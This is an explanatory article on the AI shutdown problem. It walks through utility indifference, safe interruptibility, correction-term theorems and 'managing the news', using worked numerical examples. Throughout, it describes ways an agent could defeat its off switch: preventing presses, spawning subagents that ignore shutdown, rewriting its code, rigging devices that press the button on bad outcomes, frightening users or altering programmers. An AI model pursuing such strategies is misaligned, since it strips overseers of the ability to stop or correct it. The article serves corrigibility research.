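# Do utility indifference, safe interruptibility and other shutdown guarantees hold for agents that model their own off switch?

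## What is the shutdown problem, and why would an agent interfere with its own off switch?

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when people tell it to, does not try to prevent or cause that instruction, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out the problem in a small formal model, as a test case for the wider property of corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it. In papers on the subject, "shutdown button" means any channel through which authorised people tell an agent to stop, such as a typed command or a physical switch.

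Researchers have proposed several designs and proved theorems about them. Stuart Armstrong proposed the earliest, utility indifference, before he co-wrote *Corrigibility*, which examines it. It adds a correction to the agent's goals so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. A learning agent is safely interruptible if people can interrupt it repeatedly and it still comes to act as if no interruption will ever happen again. Newer proposals give the agent incomplete preferences, so that it never prefers a longer run before shutdown to a shorter one, or the reverse. Each theorem rests on assumptions about what the agent can do and foresee, and it is an open question how many hold for an agent that understands its own off switch.

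Many existing systems do not raise the shutdown problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know that people could shut it down and cannot stop them. Whether MuZero shuts down depends only on what people want. Thornley then imagines an agent called Robot, which knows about its off switch, can disable it, and has a goal. Whether Robot shuts down also depends on its goal, and many goals give it a reason to stay on. For example, an agent built to make paperclips will make fewer of them if it is shut down. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* points out that this motive requires no separate drive to survive.

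According to Arbital's entry, writing a shutdown routine into an agent's code fails if the agent is capable enough. Suppose the agent searches for ways to make paperclips, can edit its own code, and correctly predicts that the routine will reduce the number of paperclips. Deleting the routine is then one more way to make paperclips. The safeguard therefore has to go into the agent's goals, which requires a way of writing goals down.

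### Agents, policies and utility

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each situation it might meet. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Here, saying that an agent "prefers" or "wants" something means that it acts as if it did.

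An action usually has several possible outcomes. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome given the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an expected utility maximiser takes it.

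The scale of these numbers is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every utility makes the comparison 105 against 104, and the umbrella is still the better choice. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the choice either. This arbitrariness doesn't matter for a single utility function, but it causes problems when a designer combines two.

### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues reduce the situation to three steps. The agent takes a first action. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. The agent then takes a second action, which may or may not be shutting down. For each first action, the agent has its own estimate of how likely a press is. It finds the best second action for each observation, then picks the first action with the highest expected utility.

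In the model, the programmers have two utility functions. Normal utility, U_N, scores outcomes by the task they built the agent for. It is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and they want a shutdown button because they do not trust it. Shutdown utility, U_S, scores outcomes by how well the agent shuts down after they press the button. Soares and colleagues admit that assuming a ready-made U_S is unrealistic. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building when the programmers press the button, stopping all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and dismantling the site could keep parts of the agent running for days.

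The task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
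5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

The third item is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, omits it from his version because he does not assume that it is wrong for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues keep it because of what an agent might do to get people to press the shutdown button.

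### Why joining the two functions fails

The simplest combination uses U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S when somebody does. U_S gives a high constant for shutting down and a low constant for anything else. After a press, the agent therefore does best by shutting down, which satisfies the first desideratum. Under U_S alone, any high constant above the low one produces the same behaviour, but in the combined function the agent compares the high constant with what U_N offers, so its size matters.

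Suppose an agent values continued work at 10. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 0.5. It can also interfere to lower that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but this reduces the value of continued work to 9. After a press, the agent receives a fixed utility for shutdown, whether or not it interfered. If that utility is 0, leaving the button alone yields an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, while lowering the chance of a press yields 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The table gives the expected utility of each choice for three values of shutdown.

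| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

At 0 the agent will give up some utility to keep the button from being pressed, at 20 it will give up some to get the button pressed, and at 10 neither kind of interference is worth the loss.

The first two theorems of Soares and colleagues generalise the top and bottom rows. Theorem 1 supposes that some action lowers the chance of a press but does worse on U_N, when no press comes, than a default action. There is then a threshold such that, if shutdown is worth less than the threshold, the agent prefers the manipulative action to the default. Their proof gives the threshold as

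(value of the manipulative action if no press comes) − (default chance of no press × cost) ÷ (increase in the chance of no press).

With the numbers above, this is 9 − (0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.4 = 7.75. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, an action that raises the chance of a press. The agent then prefers to cause a press above some threshold, which the same algebra shows is 10.25 with these numbers.

The agent leaves the button alone between 7.75 and 10.25, but the width of this range depends on the cost of interference. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and as the cost approaches zero, it narrows toward 10. A more capable agent will usually find less costly ways to interfere, so the designers need more precision in the cases where they are least able to check it.

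Soares and colleagues note that in this simple setting the designers can remove the agent's incentive to interfere with the button by setting the value of shutdown equal to the maximum value of U_N when nobody presses. This requires them to know that maximum in advance, and it must stay fixed. Suppose continued work unexpectedly becomes worth 30 while shutdown stays at 10. Leaving the button alone then yields 20, while preventing a press yields 27.1. If continued work instead drops to 2, leaving the button alone yields 6 and causing a press yields 9.1. Utility indifference addresses this problem with a correction term that adjusts as the agent's expectations change.

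Soares and colleagues argue that an agent that wants to be shut down can also be dangerous, because if it cannot reach the button itself, it might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) nevertheless proposes giving an AI shutdown as its primary goal, as a failsafe in case the system turns out more powerful than its makers expected. The useful task then becomes a secondary goal, or the makers promise shutdown as the reward for doing it. The paper acknowledges that the system might shut itself down by blowing up the world, launch other powerful systems first to make sure that it stays off, or delay its shutdown and do something unwelcome in the meantime.

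The two theorems show that the incentive follows if a manipulative action of the stated kind is available and the constant is badly set. They do not show how often real agents will be in that position. The definition of a manipulative action also covers some innocent ones. For example, an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent obedient, and so reassures its programmers, also gives up some utility while making a press less likely. Thorstad makes a related objection to the informal argument that almost any goal favours self-preservation. Agents may have many goals at once, and these could include a respect for human preferences that outweighs the gain from staying on. That is a fair objection to claims about what is likely, but it is less reassuring to a designer, who wants the button precisely for cases where U_N leaves out something like respect for human preferences. Thornley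 has since proved related theorems for a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers.

### Three powers over the off switch

An agent that understands its off switch can get around it in more than one way. It can change the button probability, which is the chance that the button is pressed given what the agent does. The agent in the worked example does this. Thornley mentions physical means, such as disabling the switch or blocking access to the power source, as well as promises and threats.

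An agent can also leave the button working and build subagents that ignore it. A subagent is any program, machine or successor that an agent builds or starts to act for it, including a copy of itself on another server. *Human Control* (2023) formally defines a shutdown problem so that the system counts as shut down only if its subagents have also shut down. An agent may therefore be unable to comply with a shutdown request because it has already created subagents that nobody can stop.

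The remaining power is self-modification. An agent that can rewrite its code can remove the routine that responds to the button, or replace the goals that made it respond. Arbital's entry therefore specifies that, besides behaving well when the button is pressed, the agent should approve of keeping its shutdown function and should add one if it notices that none exists.

### A button inside the agent's model, or outside it

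Whether an agent has a reason to use any of these powers depends on what its model of the world contains. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and controls, and never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can reason about her own parts, alter them, and set other optimisers running.

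Much of the theory of rational agents assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, which considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI treats its policy as fixed, so that nothing in the environment can overwrite it, yet using an off switch is very like overwriting a policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes a set of small test environments, finds the same separation throughout reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. No real system is separate in this way, because its program runs on a computer that is part of the world.

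Wrongly assuming that its chosen actions will always be carried out can keep an agent from disabling its off switch. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose executed actions may differ from the ones their policies chose, as happens when a supervisor steps in. In one grid world, a supervisor may halt the agent unless it first disables its off switch. Of the four learning algorithms trained, two learned to disable the switch and two left it alone. The two that left it alone optimise objectives that ignore such interventions, while the other two optimise objectives that account for them. Langlois and Everitt conclude that designers can deliberately make an agent ignore parts of its environment. However, in a second grid world, where drinking whisky makes the agent's later moves erratic, the two algorithms that had left the off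 switch alone also ignored this effect and went straight to the whisky.

An agent can't plan around a mechanism that its model leaves out, so a proof of good behaviour can be short. But the proof then covers only agents that have not noticed the mechanism, and Arbital's entry expresses doubt that a generally intelligent system would remain unaware of it. The three-step model is an intermediate case, because the agent's model includes the button but not the agent's own decision rule. The agent estimates the chance of a press for each first action, but the same function U determines the last action whatever the first one was.

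A guarantee is a theorem that an agent of a stated kind behaves in a stated way, together with the assumptions it needs. It survives one of the three powers if those assumptions still hold for an agent with that power, or if someone can prove the conclusion without them. Otherwise the agent may still behave well, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

The balanced value of 10 in the worked example illustrates such a test. The balance holds when the button probability changes, as long as continued work is still worth 10, because the agent can get 10 with or without a press and never more, so it gains nothing by making either case more likely. If the agent does its job with helper programs, the job is worth 10 with helpers that ignore the button and 9.9 with helpers that obey it. The simple U_S checks only the agent's own last action, so its value after a press is 10 with either kind.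 With a press probability of 0.5, the expected value is 0.5 × 9.9 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.95 with obedient helpers and 10 with disobedient ones, so the agent builds the disobedient ones. The calculation can't test self-modification, because the model contains no action that changes U.

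## How does utility indifference work, and what has been proved about it?

Utility indifference adjusts the value of shutdown to match the value of continued work, so nobody has to know either value in advance.

### Armstrong's first versions

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose goals nobody fully understands and a person with a finger on a detonator that can destroy it. The detonator adds little safety by itself, because a capable AI that planned to defect would first take control of the explosives or the person. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan, so it would probably skip that step. Indifference therefore leaves the detonator working if the AI defects, though it doesn't stop the AI from defecting.

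Setting the two values equal by hand would require knowing what the AI gains from defection. Armstrong instead ties the explosives to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, whose outcome almost always sets them off. He groups the possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. Within each group, he adjusts the utility of the worlds whose outcome sets off the explosives by subtracting their average utility and adding the average utility of the other worlds. Both outcomes then have the same average utility within each group, and he proves that the AI's decisions before the measurement do not depend on the odds of either outcome. The designers must be able to edit the utility function, but they do not need to understand it. According to Arbital, this was the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem.

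Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applies the idea to an off button. Pressing the button sends a signal along a wire, and at one point a random event either lets the signal through or, very rarely, blocks it. The agent's utility function gives both outcomes the same value. The paper then extends the method from shutdown to any change of goals. When an agent with utility function u receives a signal to switch to v, its new utility is

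v − (expected v if the change goes through) + (expected u if something blocks it),

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely to maximise u before the change and purely to maximise v afterwards, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The formula requires that the agent can produce only a bounded amount of utility.

One of his lemmas has the odd consequence that expecting to be stopped does not make the agent hurry to finish a job. Suppose the agent can raise u by 3 now or by 5 later, but not both, and it knows that its utility function will change from u to v in between. It waits, even though by the later date it will care only about v and will never take the action. Its compensation depends on what it would have achieved if it had kept u, and in that case waiting would have been the better choice.

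### Deriving the correction term

Soares and colleagues put a variation of the method into their three-step model, with the button itself in place of the random event in the wire. The combined function U equals U_N if nobody presses the button. After a press it equals U_S + f(a1), where a1 is the agent's first action and f(a1) is the correction term. For the agent to be indifferent, the two cases must have the same expected utility whatever a1 is:

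E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1).

Here E[U_N | no press; a1] means the expected value of U_N, given that the agent takes a1 and nobody then presses the button. For any particular a1, f(a1) is a single number, so it can stand outside the expectation. Rearranging gives

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

The first term is a bonus that makes up for the work the agent loses when someone presses the button, which removes the reason to prevent a press. The second is a penalty equal to what the agent expects to get from U_S after a press, which removes the reason to cause one.

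The correction term f(a1) can be calculated even though its expectations depend on the agent's second action, which the agent chooses to maximise U, and U contains f(a1). By the time the agent chooses its second action, it has already taken a1, so f(a1) adds the same amount to the utility of every remaining option. This leaves the choice unchanged, as adding 100 to every utility did in the umbrella example. After a press, the best second action is therefore whatever maximises U_S alone. One can work out the second actions first, then the correction term, and then the first action.

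### Three theorems about the corrected agent

This argument also proves Theorem 3 of Soares and colleagues, that an agent which observes a press chooses its second action exactly as a U_S maximiser would. If U_S describes a proper shutdown, the agent shuts down.

Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Of any two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U_N given no press. To see why, write v_N(a1) for that expectation. If nobody presses, the agent expects v_N(a1) by definition. If somebody presses, it expects the value of U_S, minus that same value, plus v_N(a1), which again leaves v_N(a1). Its overall expected utility is therefore

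(chance of no press) × v_N(a1) + (chance of a press) × v_N(a1) = v_N(a1).

The probability of a button press does not affect the agent's expected utility, so the agent will not give up any amount of U_N, however small, to make a press more or less likely.

In the worked example with shutdown worth 0, the correction gives these numbers:

| | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
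|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a press | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Value if nobody presses | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Correction term | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Value after a press | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Expected utility | 10 | 9 | 9 |

If shutdown is worth 20 instead, the correction terms become −10, −11 and −11, and the last row stays the same, so the designers no longer have to set the value of shutdown between 7.75 and 10.25. The correction also works if the value of continued work changes. If that value rises to 30, the agent compares 30 with 29, and if it falls to 2, the agent compares 2 with 1.

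By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button, and it goes on acting as a U_N maximiser if nobody does. Soares and colleagues found that such an agent can still have a motive to manage the news, which means arranging for the button to be pressed exactly when things go badly.

Theorem 4 rules out interference only when interfering would lower the agent's utility. If the agent can make a press less likely without losing utility, it is indifferent between interfering and not, and the theorem does not determine which it chooses. If interference helps with the work, the agent interferes. Armstrong acknowledges that an indifferent agent may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials. In the example, if the parts would raise the value of continued work from 10 to 10.2, the agent takes them. He concludes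 that designers must combine indifference with more active measures. By the same theorem, the agent will not give up even a little utility to make its subagents obey the button.

### Events the agent cannot influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, collect five methods that serve three goals. The first goal is to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate the event. The second is to make the agent act as if an event could never happen. The third is to move the agent from one reward to another without affecting what it does beforehand. They achieve this third goal with a correction much like the one from 2015.

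Their running example is a robot at a concert venue. It gives wristbands at the door to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. At the door, it loses a point each time it asks for identification and each time a human catches it making a mistake about a wristband. Humans check 1% of guests. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses a point for serving someone without one. Half the guests are old enough, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates whether they are old enough two times out of three. The robot's expected score is about 0.50 points per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone. Like a shutdown button, the wristband is a signal that should govern the robot's later behaviour but that the robot can tamper with.

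Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if the agent's actions can't change its expected probability. Their "policy counterfactual" method replaces a riggable event with an unriggable one. In their example, a robot can give guests wristbands, and its reward for serving a guest drinks depends on whether the guest has one. The method makes the reward depend instead on whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's identification, which depends only on the guest's age. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

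This method does not suit a shutdown button, because the agent would respond to what people would have done if it had followed some default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the method is no use when people need actual control over the agent. For such cases they offer a "causal counterfactual", which ties the reward to substitute events that the agent cannot influence but that match the real event closely enough to guide its behaviour. In the example, the two substitutes are a human checking the guest and finding valid identification, and a human checking and finding none. The bar reward then counts only for guests whom a human checks, and the robot can't decide which of those guests end up with wristbands. If the real event becomes certain whatever the agent does, the agent maximises the reward for that event. With a shutdown button, the agent would therefore obey once it could no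 longer influence whether the button is pressed, but the designers would first have to find suitable substitutes for a press.

### In what sense indifference equals disbelief

The remaining method makes precise the idea that an indifferent agent ignores an event. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare two agents betting on a coin. One is certain that the coin will land tails. The other has accurate beliefs but receives a fixed reward if the coin lands heads, whatever it bet. Both will bet on tails at any odds, because the second agent's bet affects its reward only if the coin lands tails.

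The general result is that an agent with reward R that treats an unriggable event Z as impossible behaves the same way as an agent that receives a constant c when Z happens and R otherwise. The second agent's expected reward is

(chance of Z) × c + (chance of not Z) × (expected R given not Z).

If the agent can't affect the chance of Z, its behaviour affects only one part of this, the expected R given not Z, which the first agent also maximises.

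The equivalence fails for an ordinary shutdown button because the agent can change the chance of a press. In the first worked example, an agent that received a constant of 0 after a press gave up utility to prevent one. The correction by Soares and colleagues fixes this by replacing the constant with v_N(a1), the utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button. The agent then gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, so it acts as if it believed no press would happen, even though it can influence whether one does. This is the correction's main advance over a constant for an agent that understands its off switch.

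*Indifference utility functions* describes a variant that ignores a different event. In *Indifference utility functions*, the agent keeps utility u unless someone presses the button and the change to v goes through. In that case its utility is v plus

E[u | press, change fails] − E[v | press, change goes through].

When it calculates expected utility, the agent plans as if people may press the button but the change will always fail. Other effects of a press therefore still influence its choices. If people evacuate the factory whenever they press the button, and this slows the work, the agent has a reason unrelated to shutdown to avoid a press.

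In all these designs, the disbelief describes only how the agent plans. Its actual beliefs can be accurate, and it may correctly predict that someone will press the button in an hour. Armstrong rejects giving the agent a false belief instead, because "the button will never be pushed" is hard to define and false beliefs could have unpredictable effects in a very capable system. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* adds that an agent with a false belief would still prefer one outcome to the other, so it might act to change the belief back.

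### The incentive to control the button

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a way to check how the correction affects the agent's incentives. They represent a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show the direct effects among the agent's decision, its utility and other variables. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if, under every optimal policy, its expected utility would change if its action stayed the same but that variable behaved as it would have under a different action.

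They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. The shutdown model has such a path, because the first action affects whether someone presses the button, and a press affects the utility. The correction leaves this path in place, since a press still determines which function scores the outcome. Whether the incentive exists therefore depends on the model's specific probabilities and utilities.

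With shutdown worth 0 and no correction, the agent's best action is to prevent a press, which yields 8.1. If it keeps that action but the chance of a press returns to 0.5, its expected utility falls to 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so it has an incentive to control the button. With the correction, its best action is to leave the button alone, which yields 10. Its expected utility stays at 10 if the chance of a press moves to 0.1 or 0.9, so the incentive is gone. This works because a press in this example gives no information about how well the work is going. A diagram with no path would give a firmer guarantee, because no choice of numbers could create the incentive.

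Designers want the agent's second action to depend on the button. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive and mention shutdown as a case where it is desirable. The corrected agent has this incentive whenever the best second action under U_S differs from the best one under U_N.

In an earlier paper on the same approach, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) warn that removing the incentive on one variable may achieve little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, suppose a factory runs faster when the programmers are away. An indifferent agent then has a reason to send them home, which makes them less likely to press the shutdown button even though the agent has no interest in the button.

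### What the proofs assume

The correction has to use the agent's own expectations. Suppose the designers calculate the correction from outside estimates of 10 for undisturbed work and 9 for work after interference, while the agent expects 14 and 13. Leaving the button alone then yields 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, and preventing a press yields 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 9 = 12.6, so the agent prevents it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of the world, but they add that if its model is wrong, the correction should use the same wrong model. Consistency is therefore enough to make the agent indifferent, although an agent with a poor model may still do its work badly. Soares and colleagues note that over a longer run the correction needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history of actions and observations, which makes it harder to keep consistent.

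The formula also requires that both a press and no press remain possible. If some first action makes a press certain, "expected U_N given no press" is undefined for that action, and so is the correction. Armstrong's 2010 report recommends a quantum measurement partly because the calculation could divide zero by zero if the AI worked out in advance that one outcome was impossible.

The theorems take U_S as given. Once the shutdown button is pressed, the agent maximises only U_S, so if U_S is misspecified, the agent pursues the wrong goal with all its ability. Soares and colleagues point out that even a sensible instruction, such as disposing of dangerous materials before stopping, could lead to outcomes that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

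Finally, the designers must specify in advance which observations count as a press, and the agent is indifferent only to those. Suppose they list the button but not a power cut. If a power cut would end the work and leave the agent with 0 utility, the agent will give up some utility to protect its power supply, as it would without the correction.

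## Can an indifferent agent still gain by changing the chance that its button is pressed?

The correction term removed the incentive to interfere in the worked example, where a press was unrelated to how well the work was going. An agent that can make a press depend on good or bad luck can still gain from it.

### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show that an indifferent agent can still gain by changing the chance that its button is pressed. The agent observes whether the button has been pressed and how the coin landed. Its normal utility is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. It can either watch the coin or build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

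The corrected agent values each first action at v_N(a1), the expected U_N given that it takes that action and the button is not pressed afterward. If it only watches, whether the button is pressed is independent of the coin, so the value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the value is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The agent therefore builds the arm.

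The arm has no effect on the coin. The agent can know this, and it still expects tails half the time. The problem is that the formula takes an average "given no press", which excludes every case that contains a press. The arm causes a press when the coin lands tails, so the tails cases are left out of the average. After a press, the correction term gives the agent this average, so it expects 10 even when the coin lands tails.

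Theorem 4 still holds here, because it rules out giving up any v_N to change the chance of a press, and the arm raises v_N. If building the arm uses up 3 units of U_N, the agent builds it anyway, because it gets 7 with the arm and 5 without it. It would build the arm for any loss below 5 units.

Soares and colleagues call this behaviour "managing the news", after the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory. That theory rates an act by how good a sign it is, whether or not it causes the good outcome. Taken naively, it can imply that people should avoid the doctor because people who visit doctors are more often ill. The corrected agent makes the same kind of mistake about the arm.

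### Long shots, provoked presses and disabled triggers

The gain grows as the good outcome becomes rarer. Suppose an agent can choose between a project that is certainly worth 9 and a gamble that is worth 10 one time in a thousand and otherwise nothing. The gamble alone has an expected value of 0.01. If the agent adds a device that presses the button whenever the gamble fails, it values the combination at 10 and prefers it to the safe project. It then gets shut down 999 times in a thousand. Soares and colleagues warn of this pattern, in which an agent takes wild gambles and has its button pressed in all but the best outcomes.

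Soares and colleagues suggest that an agent that can't reach the button might commit in advance to doing something destructive whenever events go badly for it, so that people press the button in those cases. A shorter version appears in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reprints material written to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that version, the AI terrifies its user after every setback.

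In both versions, the motive exists before the agent knows whether a setback will happen. Once a setback has happened and the agent knows about it, the agent's expectations already include it. If the correction term is recalculated at that point, a press no longer improves anything. To act on the motive in time, the agent needs a device, a subagent or some way to bind its own later behaviour. This requirement limits the problem, but a capable agent will often have at least one of these.

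In the reverse case, a mechanism already presses the button on *good* news. If an arm presses the button when the coin lands heads, the coin has landed tails in every case where the button isn't pressed, so those cases are worth 0. Removing the arm restores the value to 5, so the agent will give up as much as 5 units of utility to remove it. This is probably the more worrying case, because good news by U_N's standard can be bad news for people. An agent that counts paperclips would regard control of the world's steel as very good news, and people would want to stop it then. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that foresees this reaction has an incentive to modify the programmers so that they no longer react that way.

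Arbital treats this as an instance of a general problem, in which an agent has a motive to manipulate an observation because its utility function depends on that observation in a naive way.

### Supposing that no press occurs

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might remove the motive to manage the news, but leave the details to later work. The agent would ask what would follow if something outside the situation held the button unpressed, rather than what the world is like in the cases where no press happens. This intervention, written do(no press) in causal models, overrides whatever would have pressed the button and leaves unchanged everything that doesn't depend on the button, including the coin.

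The repaired agent ranks its first actions by E[U_N | do(no press); a1]. If it builds the arm, the coin still lands tails half the time and the arm still swings, but the calculation assumes that the button doesn't register it. The value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as for watching. Building the arm also takes some effort, which the table leaves out, so the agent prefers to watch.

| First action | Expected U_N given no press | Expected U_N under do(no press) |
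|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 |
| Build an arm that presses on tails | 10 | 5 |
| Leave in place an arm that presses on heads | 0 | 5 |

This repair fails if the designers keep the original utility function and change only the bonus in the correction term, from E[U_N | no press; a1] to E[U_N | do(no press); a1]. With the arm in place, the agent gets 10 when the coin lands heads. When it lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent expects the new bonus, which is 5. The arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so the agent still builds it. To bring the value down to 5, the bonus after a press has to depend on how the coin landed. If the button is pressed on tails, the agent should receive what it would have earned on tails with the button unpressed, which is 0.

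In Armstrong's earlier designs, the agent plans as if a random event had blocked the button's signal. This avoids the coin problem in another way. The random event is independent of the coin, so heads and tails remain equally likely in the cases where the signal fails, and the arm is worth 5. Soares and colleagues gave up this protection when they replaced the random event with the button itself.

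The supposition also has to apply at a specific point in the chain from people's alarm to the agent's shutdown. If it applies at the button, the agent plans for a world in which worried people press the button and nothing happens. Those people might then cut the power. Unless the designers counted cutting the power as a press, the agent has a reason to keep people from becoming worried.

### Is the narrow problem solved?

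A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that Armstrong's indifference, with a known adjustment against managing the news, "fully solves the narrow problem" of swapping between two utility functions at any moment without giving the AI a motive to control the switch. The reprinted material the commenter is replying to presents this swap as a problem that workshops full of mathematicians failed to solve.

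The commenter imagines two people walking around London. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter. If anything sets it off, Bob's destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral, and a payment keeps his expected earnings the same. For example, if he is then 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10. Bob therefore has no reason to grab the transmitter or to keep Alice from using it.

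Whether this also stops Bob from managing the news depends on what the payment is based on. Suppose midnight is 100 minutes away, and the walk to the bridge is equally likely to take 20 minutes, if the streets are clear, or 60, if they are crowded. Bob will earn £80 or £40, an average of £60. He could ask a friend to check the streets and set off the transmitter only if they are crowded. If the payment is based only on where Bob is standing, it guarantees him an expected £60 after the change, and his average rises to (80 + 60) ÷ 2 = £70. If it is also based on the crowds, it guarantees him £40 after the change, and his average stays at £60.

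The commenter does require the calculation to include traffic conditions at the time of the press, and suggests that an actuary who knows everything that happened could do it afterwards. The claim seems right on those terms. But the calculation has to cover everything the press might depend on, and an agent that can build its own triggers can make a press depend on nearly anything. The guarantee therefore holds only if the causal model is at least as detailed as the agent's own schemes.

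Another commenter in the same discussion points to *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which also uses do(·) instead of conditioning. Its AI contains two decision-makers. One maximises normal utility under do(unpressed), and the other maximises shutdown utility under do(pressed). The AI takes a default action unless both agree on another, so the second decision-maker can block actions before the button is pressed. One reply to the proposal objects that the balance may fail if one decision-maker becomes much cleverer, and that each would have a motive to destroy the other to remove its veto. That motive would replace the motive to interfere with the button.

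### Betting that no press will come

The word "narrow" matters in the commenter's claim because, as the commenter openly says, Bob behaves oddly in another way. Suppose a route one minute longer would bring him close to both the bridge and the cathedral. He won't take it, however likely Alice is to use the transmitter, because the compensation will make up for any loss.

The same indifference leads to bad gambles. Suppose someone offers the repaired agent a bet that gains 1 unit of U_N if the button stays unpressed and loses 100 if it is pressed, and suppose that a press is 90% likely whatever the agent does. The bet changes expected U_N by

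0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.9.

Under do(no press), the agent counts only the gain of 1, so it accepts even if it correctly believes that a press is 90% likely. Including the loss in the shutdown utility, U_S, doesn't help either, because the correction term subtracts whatever the agent expects from U_S after a press.

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* gives a version in which the bet clearly has no influence on the button. The agent places the bet in a sealed container that stays shut for 364 days, until long after it is settled whether the button was pressed. The bet creates one paperclip if the button wasn't pressed and destroys a million if it was, and the agent accepts it. Anyone who understands the design could profit from such an agent at the expense of the people it works for. A reply to *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* treats bad bets as a failure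 to solve the shutdown problem, because a solution shouldn't make the agent less competent.

### Why better bets bring the motive back

The impossibility proof shows that nobody can remove the bad bets while keeping full indifference. It uses two conditions. Under "sane pure bets", if two actions lead to the same chance of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility. Under "weak indifference", if one action is better than another both given a press and given no press, the agent prefers it, regardless of how either action affects the chance of a press.

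A commenter recasts the original story, about a courier and two countries at war, in terms of shutdown. The agent can act in a way that looks dangerous, so that people probably press the button, or in a way that looks safe, so that they probably don't. It can also bet that the button will be pressed, by sticking to work that is easy to interrupt, or that it won't be, by investing in long projects. Two of the four combinations carry a small extra penalty of 0.1.

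| Choice | Value if no press | Value if press | Chance of no press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: look dangerous, bet on no press | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B: look dangerous, bet on a press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C: look safe, bet on a press | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D: look safe, bet on no press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

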